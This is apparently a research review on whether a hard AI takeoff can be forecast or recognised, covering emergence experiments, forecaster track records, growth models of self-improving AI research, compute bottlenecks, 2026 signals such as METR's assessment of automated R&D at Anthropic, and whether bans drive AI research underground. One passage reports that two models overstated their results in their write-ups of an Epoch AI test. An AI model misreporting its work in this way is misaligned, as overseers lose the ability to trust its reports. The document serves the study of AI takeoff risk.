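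Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups when they measured loss on the task, a gradual measure, which counts against the view that the whole effect comes from harsh scoring. They did find one sharp boundary in the addition task, a minimum size below which models failed with every seed. But that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so the size at which a typical training run first succeeds is a poor guide to the size at which success becomes possible.

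Retraining large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of existing Qwen2.5 models and trained them further with 80 different seeds. With one mixture of training data, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups on a multiple-choice exam. Some scored near zero because they did not answer with a letter, as the exam required, while the others scored at least as well as guessing. Models three times as large reliably learned the format. This is a real difference in behaviour, but learning to answer with a letter is much simpler than learning to do research.

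In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, at sizes of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten seeds, with 154 saved copies per seed. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers ending in 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to continue with 9. The researchers counted the ability as present once the model rated the correct token most likely.

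The ability appeared at very different points in training for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The change was also abrupt on a continuous measure. The probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, copies were saved 1,000 steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues found the same behaviour in three more tasks, including working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people.

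Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens to predict the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which draws on different earlier tokens. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, some heads must pick out the previous token and others must find the matching place in the sequence's earlier occurrence. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model with the ability and inserted them into the saved copy just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which means the earlier copy already had almost everything else it needed.

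Further experiments used artificial puzzles for which the researchers knew the right pattern in advance. The models learned one puzzle easily, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the input was longer. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right pattern, it learned almost immediately. A flat line on a graph of progress therefore doesn't show whether a model is far from learning something or missing only one piece.

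Measurements inside the model might distinguish them. But Baherwani and colleagues knew which patterns to insert only because they had a later model that already used them, or because they had designed the puzzle. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model is about to become good at AI research has neither advantage.

A change of design can also make a forecast wrong. A network design called MLP-Mixer learned one of the puzzles about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on another. If a developer switched to a better design, abilities might arrive much sooner than earlier models suggested.

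These experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones and mostly tested elementary skills. Baherwani and colleagues say they do not know whether the results carry over to larger models and harder tasks. Large models learn simple skills reliably, so luck probably matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn, which are the ones a takeoff forecaster would care about. A developer that trains one flagship model at a time sees only one of the possible outcomes.

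Some jumps in capability come after training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. This didn't require a bigger model, so even a complete record of earlier training runs would not have shown when the jump would come. They conclude that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and don't yet know whether new prediction methods will help.

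### How forecasters have done

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question about AI progress on which their forecasts would differ. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

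Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a fairly weak result, and both had thought the event unlikely. The 2025 result is also poor evidence for a sudden jump, because DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024. It surprised people who had made their forecasts in 2021 much more than people who had been watching in 2024.

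Forecasters in one survey expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to be 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 40.7%, according to the research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research engineering and fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. Their main error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

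Longer-term forecasts were much too low. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September of that year.

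Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

A steady trend can produce a change that fast. If the odds of a model solving a typical problem had grown by about 61% every month, the score would have risen from 5% to 10% in less than two months, then from 10% to 90% in about nine. The real path was surely less regular. A forecaster who knew the growth rate could have predicted the whole climb, but waiting for high scores before taking the trend seriously would have left only a few months, about as long as a hard takeoff might last.

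Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by various groups. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

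Extrapolating a trend did not always give an accurate forecast either. In early 2026, AI agents could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. Bengio and colleagues calculated that if this continued, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may not have done so with 80% reliability, but progress was evidently faster than the trend.

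Most of these mistakes were about the speed of progress rather than an unforeseen jump, and nearly all were in the same direction. A forecaster can correct for a consistent bias while it lasts, but the correction would be harder to trust for a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can say how reliable its methods are. The median date that AI experts gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys about a year apart. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect a break in a trend as well as extend the trend. Forecasters' accuracy in predicting benchmark results a year ahead is some reason for confidence in forecasts about the next model, but much less in forecasts about AI that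 has begun to improve itself.

### Jumps in older technologies

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how often other technologies had jumped ahead of their trends. It counted a discontinuity when a single advance pushed some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate.

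AI Impacts looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each equalled more than a hundred years of earlier progress on at least one measure, along with 53 others that were smaller or less clear. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Nuclear weapons made the largest jump, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy an explosive released for its weight, though they were not clearly an advance on cost.

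Large jumps happen, but they are uncommon and often confined to one measure. They are probably even less common than the counts suggest, because AI Impacts chose some of its trends after people had suggested that they contained a jump. Among its AI cases, the rating of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's 2012 victory in image recognition was not a ten-year jump over the results of the previous two years either.

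Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can understate them in a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 140,000. An advance from half-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person 36 working years would only just count as a ten-year jump. A hard takeoff might therefore not register as a large discontinuity by this standard, even though the people living through it would experience it as one.

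Some of the ten events were also easy to foresee by other means. People could not have predicted the size of the *Great Eastern* from the trend in ships, but they could have read about the plans or watched the builders at work in London. Physicists discussed the possibility of an atomic bomb for years before one existed, though governments kept the work secret once they began building one. People who have only the trend cannot predict an event that breaks it. Knowing what a laboratory is trying to build, and how close it has come, can be more useful than a long series of past scores.

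### What more groups do to a forecast

Dispersed research makes a breakthrough harder to locate but can make its date easier to predict, for the same reason that an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city better than a fire in one house.

Suppose each of twenty independent groups has a 5% chance per year of a breakthrough that could start a takeoff. The chance that all of them fail in a given year is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Over three years, the chance of a breakthrough is 14% with one group and 95% with twenty. A forecaster could therefore be 95% confident that some group would succeed within three years, but would have only a one-in-twenty chance of naming the first group to do so.

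The more plausible it is that any of many groups could start a takeoff, the easier it is to predict that one of them will, which weakens the sceptics' argument. A government can prepare without knowing which group it will be, but inspectors need to know which group to inspect and where to find it.

The 5% is an invented number, and the calculation also depends on the groups being independent. Real groups read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy chips from the same few companies. Nearly all of them build transformers, so they may all be stuck on the same problem. If all the groups succeeded or failed together, twenty groups would have the same 5% chance as one.

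The groups' chances of success are probably partly linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce the breakthrough at all. If they can, each group has a 10% chance a year, and if they can't, each has none. Any one group still has a 5% chance in the first year, but the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is 44%, compared with 64% if their chances were independent. After three years it is about 50% instead of 95%, and waiting longer hardly raises it. A year without a breakthrough is also much more informative than it would be if the chances were independent, and should lower a forecaster's estimate that current methods will work from 50% to about 11%.

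A published discovery, a leak or an employee who changes jobs may also let several laboratories make the same advance within months, as happened with AlexNet. Predicting which one will be first would then matter less, because others would be close behind.

The groups are also far from equal. Suppose three large developers each have a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year, while seventeen small groups each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one breakthrough in a year is about 50%, not very different from the original 64%, but the large developers now account for about 97% of the expected breakthroughs. If chips are as important as the history of AI inventions suggests, this version is more realistic, and a forecaster can predict a good deal about where a breakthrough will happen as well as when.

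## Can the start of a takeoff be recognised from the pace of AI research?

A forecaster who cannot predict when or where a hard takeoff will begin might still notice one in its first weeks. The pace of AI research is the natural sign to watch, because in an intelligence explosion each improvement speeds up the next. But research can also speed up for a while without exploding. Economists have a simple model that distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

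### A model of self-improving software

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. Let R be the total research done so far, and S the level of software, measured by how much research the chips can do in a month. Assume that software improves as a power of research:

S = R^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the level of software. If r is 0.5, doubling the research raises the level by only 41%, because good ideas have become harder to find. Since AI does the research, the pace of research is proportional to S. With suitable units,

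dR/dt = R^r

where dR/dt is the research done per unit of time. Each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the last one, but the AI works 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so AI keeps improving but ever more slowly. Ten doublings multiply the total research by about a thousand:

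| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 1.7 months | 1.1 years |

An r above 1 is not enough for a hard takeoff. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes more than a month for about the first three years, which would give people plenty of time to notice. In the model, progress then becomes infinite within about eight months, though real progress would be finite. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how far AI could improve first.

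### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They split r into two parts, r = λ/β. Here λ is how strongly progress responds to the amount of research labour, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. (The simple model above sets λ to 1.)

Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

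The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. If the first doubling of research takes six months, the first five together take about 45 months at the low end of the first interval and 11 months at the high end.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas most economists expect progress to less than double because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow very gradually. This isn't a proper correction, since the estimates of λ and β depend on each other, but it shows how easily r could fall below 1.

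Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude proxy. Compute was growing quickly over the same period, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from more compute, which would make the true r lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Both would make the true r higher.

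If r is close to 1, researchers could not quickly tell whether it is above or below 1, even with good data. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.8 months when r is 1.05 and 6.2 months when r is 0.95. That is a difference of less than two weeks, even though progress eventually explodes in the first case and fades in the second.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better, without assuming that AI does all the research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

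By these figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have historically grown at about the same rate, so the acceleration would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly doubled research effort. This requires about 15% more research productivity per point.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since the company released its first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably below 9%.

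But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.4 over the first ten points and from 1.4 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold.

An acceleration can also be real but temporary. Suppose training a model involves two equally large computations, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that one entirely, the total amount of computation would only halve. Progress would surge and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can easily check whether a change worked. Someone watching the surge from outside could easily mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

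### Too many researchers, too few chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson's 2025 post *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the objection that a shortage of compute could stop the feedback loop. A company might have millions of AI researchers but too few chips to run all their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute as a question about how easily thinking can replace compute. They model research effort as

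F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, more careful thinking can make up for missing experiments. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort however much labour a company adds.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises slightly less than twofold, and even infinite labour would only double it.

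Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw compute, they got a σ of −0.10, because those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, yet the companies kept shifting their spending from staff to compute. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

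The answer depends on whether researchers need nearly full-sized experiments. More efficient algorithms would not remove this need, because they reduce the compute required for an experiment and for a full-sized model in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is a reason to doubt that such extrapolation always works.

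The data cannot show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

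People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a collection of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number of tasks that need a human. If a company had ten million AI programmers but only three people who could judge which results matter, the pace of its research would soon be limited by how fast those three could work.

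### How long each round takes

The equation for r treats improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in rounds. They train a model, put it to work on research, and use the results to train the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he proves that AI can improve without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. They do if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in a speed explosion. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

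If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, but the curve never becomes vertical. Ord considers this the default form of very fast growth. It could still produce a hard takeoff, since each round could bring a huge improvement.

Long training rounds make a takeoff harder to recognise. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. A six-month takeoff would then consist of two rounds, and an observer needs at least three points to see a line curving upwards. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, which would give observers more points but also speed up the takeoff.

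In November 2026 Luuk argued that physical experiments cap the speed of progress more firmly, because intelligence helps an agent choose experiments but not run them faster. In his model, if a fraction f of the available experiments is worth running, an agent with skill β picks a good one with probability β + (1−β)f. When f is 10%, an agent with a skill of 0.9 progresses 4.8 times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1, and this ratio never exceeds nine, however rare good experiments are.

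The ceiling of nine comes from the skill levels Luuk chose, and a weaker comparison agent would raise it. Luuk also exempts purely digital work, which includes most AI research, so his argument applies more to what a takeoff could do to the physical world in its first months than to the takeoff itself.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the rest of the economy hardly changes. The pace of research would then be an earlier sign of a takeoff than the economic figures, where Christiano hopes to see it coming.

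### The signals of late 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

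In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can contribute a great deal in this way without accelerating progress. If ideas get harder to find every year, a company may need more and more AI labour just to maintain its pace. Kavukcuoglu's statement is therefore compatible with progress that isn't accelerating, though he may also have been thinking of newer results.

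METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

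When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Google DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's faster one could both be right, since the companies use different indices and may get different amounts of help from AI.

To recognise a takeoff, an observer would have to see the pace of research keep rising. A single doubling would not show that r is above 1, because giving every researcher a good AI assistant might double the pace once, after which progress could continue at the new rate or fade. Suppose an index normally gains one point a month, and individual models score up to three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the extra gain after three months is only three points, which is within the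 usual scatter. After six months it is six points, which is hard to dismiss, but by then a six-month takeoff would be over. METR had about a year of data since the acceleration began, and its estimate was still very uncertain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That is a larger gain than the fourfold increase in productivity that its engineers reported or the doubled pace that METR estimated, which suggests that the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to actual improvement in models. The comparison is loose because the three figures cover different periods. Still, an engineer who produces eight times as much code must wait for the same experiments to finish, and may be writing code that previously wouldn't have been worth the effort.

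Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the inventive part of research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) gives an early answer of "No". Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

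Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double a team's pace by programming and running experiments even if it cannot invent the team's best ideas. But the result is evidence that these two models could not have taken over the research completely. Two newer models did better, but their training data already included the human method, so nobody can tell how much of it they would have invented on their own. Testers will keep having this problem, because a published discovery stops being a valid test of a model once it enters that model's training data.

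On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributing forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

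The forecast was based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, presumably METR's estimate from five days earlier. If so, treating the forecast and the estimate as separate warnings would count the same evidence twice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks a takeoff would probably be disastrous, reports that METR's findings also moved many other people towards earlier dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because bottlenecks often become visible only once something runs into them.

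### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that no sign of approaching human-level AI would persuade everyone to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists pumped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Students in the groups saw that the others looked calm and concluded that there was probably no emergency.

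Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. AI might produce many warning signs, but he expected people to be able to explain away each one until it was too late. He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.

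Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

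METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. This supports Yudkowsky, because two groups looked at much the same evidence and still could not say for certain whether AI had crossed the threshold. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether AI had crossed a threshold of two would depend on the analyst's choices.

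Other events fit Yudkowsky's prediction less well. Many forecasters changed their minds after METR's assessment, and several now openly predict that AI will be able to replace the best researchers within about a year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down. So some of the people closest to the research are raising the alarm, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison with the calm students suggests they would stay quiet. But rival companies and governments still haven't agreed on a signal that they would treat as a reason to act.

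A better alarm would need an agreed measure and an agreed response when that measure passes a given level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. This looks like rapid progress towards that threshold, though any such figure depends on how one counts the work. The automated half might consist of the easier tasks, and a company that wanted to avoid setting off the alarm could divide its tasks differently.

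### Inside and outside the laboratory

Outsiders can test released models, track their prices and give them research problems, as Epoch AI did. They can also read what companies choose to publish. These public signals are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests of released models also come late, because companies use new systems internally first. In a fast takeoff, the best public model might be several versions behind the one doing the research.

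Most of the numbers needed to estimate the strength of the feedback loop exist only inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues list as examples the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the division of research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. They found no public data on how much of that spending goes to running AI workers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

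Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, compute is the bottleneck. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who deal with these constraints every day.

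Letting auditors in solves only part of the problem. METR saw far more than the public, but not everything, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since details of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same, but it means the best evidence of a takeoff may also be the most dangerous to publish. An auditor could share that evidence with a government in confidence, and rules could require companies to report it, but outside researchers still couldn't check the conclusions.

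All of these signals come from companies that admit they are building advanced AI and publish at least something about it. A covert project would publish no index, answer no surveys and release no models for anyone to test.

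## Would restricting AI research drive it underground?

The sceptics' third claim is that a ban on AI research would stop only those who obey it, and everyone else would continue in secret. The argument predates modern AI, and most of the people who first made it were thinking about other technologies. They disagreed about what a ban would do, and some versions of the argument are much easier to defend than others.

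### From Vinge to Belrose

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared the result. Advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not mention secrecy, so the "someone else" could be a rival country working openly.

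In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research in the most dangerous areas.

Several technologists replied within months. The philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unilateral disarmament, because only responsible people would comply. Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, went furthest, saying in an interview that June that relinquishment "is not effective at all" unless it is completely effective, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He argued that if 99.99% of people complied, the other 0.01% would develop the technology.

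In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that abandoning broad fields of technology "will only push these technologies underground", beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then, he thought, have a monopoly on the expertise. He did support narrower bans, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists never to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

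Kurzweil's position is hard to reconcile with Merkle's, since a terrorist can ignore a narrow ban as easily as a broad one. Kurzweil's position makes more sense as a claim about how many people a ban turns into lawbreakers. Nearly every nanotechnologist could still work legally under a ban on self-copying machines, but a ban on all nanotechnology would force them to change careers or work in secret. By the same reasoning, a limit on the largest training runs should drive fewer people underground than a ban on all AI research. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, would object that AI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

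In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis applied the argument to AI in detail. He thought a treaty against AI would be even harder to verify than one against nuclear weapons, because researchers might reach AI by many routes and their work "can be done in a garage". He also rejected Joy's idea of a Hippocratic oath for scientists. He expected that many scientists would refuse to take it, governments would not let others keep it, and private industry would pay well for breaking it. He also thought that even a willing scientist could not tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

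The remark about garages is outdated, since leading models now need thousands of chips, but the point about unpredictable discoveries still holds. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so a censor might have approved it as translation research.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes the version of this argument that is closest to current policy. She assumes that a real pause would cover only some countries. She predicts that illegal laboratories would then appear inside those countries and rent hardware abroad, while the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters than the law covers but using them more efficiently. Belrose separately argues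 that a pause would make a later takeoff faster.

### What the argument needs

These writers share an argument with five premises:

1. AI is so valuable that some people will go on developing it whatever the law says.
2. The people who obey the law will be the more responsible ones.
3. The people who break it can hide.
4. They can still build the dangerous technology, soon enough to matter.
5. What they build will be more dangerous than what the open field would have built.

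Few people would dispute that some would break the law. It is also plausible that the more responsible people would obey it, but a law-abiding company can still be reckless, and a researcher who breaks a ban in the hope of curing a disease might be very careful. Whether lawbreakers can hide depends mostly on how well inspectors can find chips and monitor researchers. Merkle's claim that a ban achieves nothing if some people evade it depends on the last two premises, and he did not defend either in the interview.

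### How much would a leaky ban slow research?

Merkle's claim would be true if the 0.01% could do the whole field's work in the same time, which is implausible for most research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort put into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Researchers would risk prison and social stigma, and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

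How much a restriction slows progress depends on how strongly speed responds to research effort. If speed is proportional to effort, and 5% of the effort survives, progress would run at 5% of its old speed. If researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, losing many of them matters less. Speed might then grow only with the square root of effort, and the same cut would leave progress at about 22% of its old speed.

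Suppose the remaining work would take the whole open field three years:

| Effort that survives | Time needed if speed is proportional to effort | Time needed if speed grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 9 years |
| 5% | 60 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 300 years | 30 years |
| 0.01% (Merkle's example) | 30,000 years | 300 years |

Even on the assumption that favours Merkle, his 0.01% would take three centuries. A ban that lets through as much research as Scher expects could still stretch three years to between nine and 300. The larger numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because chips and methods would get cheaper over such long periods. But a ban that doesn't stop all research can still delay it a great deal.

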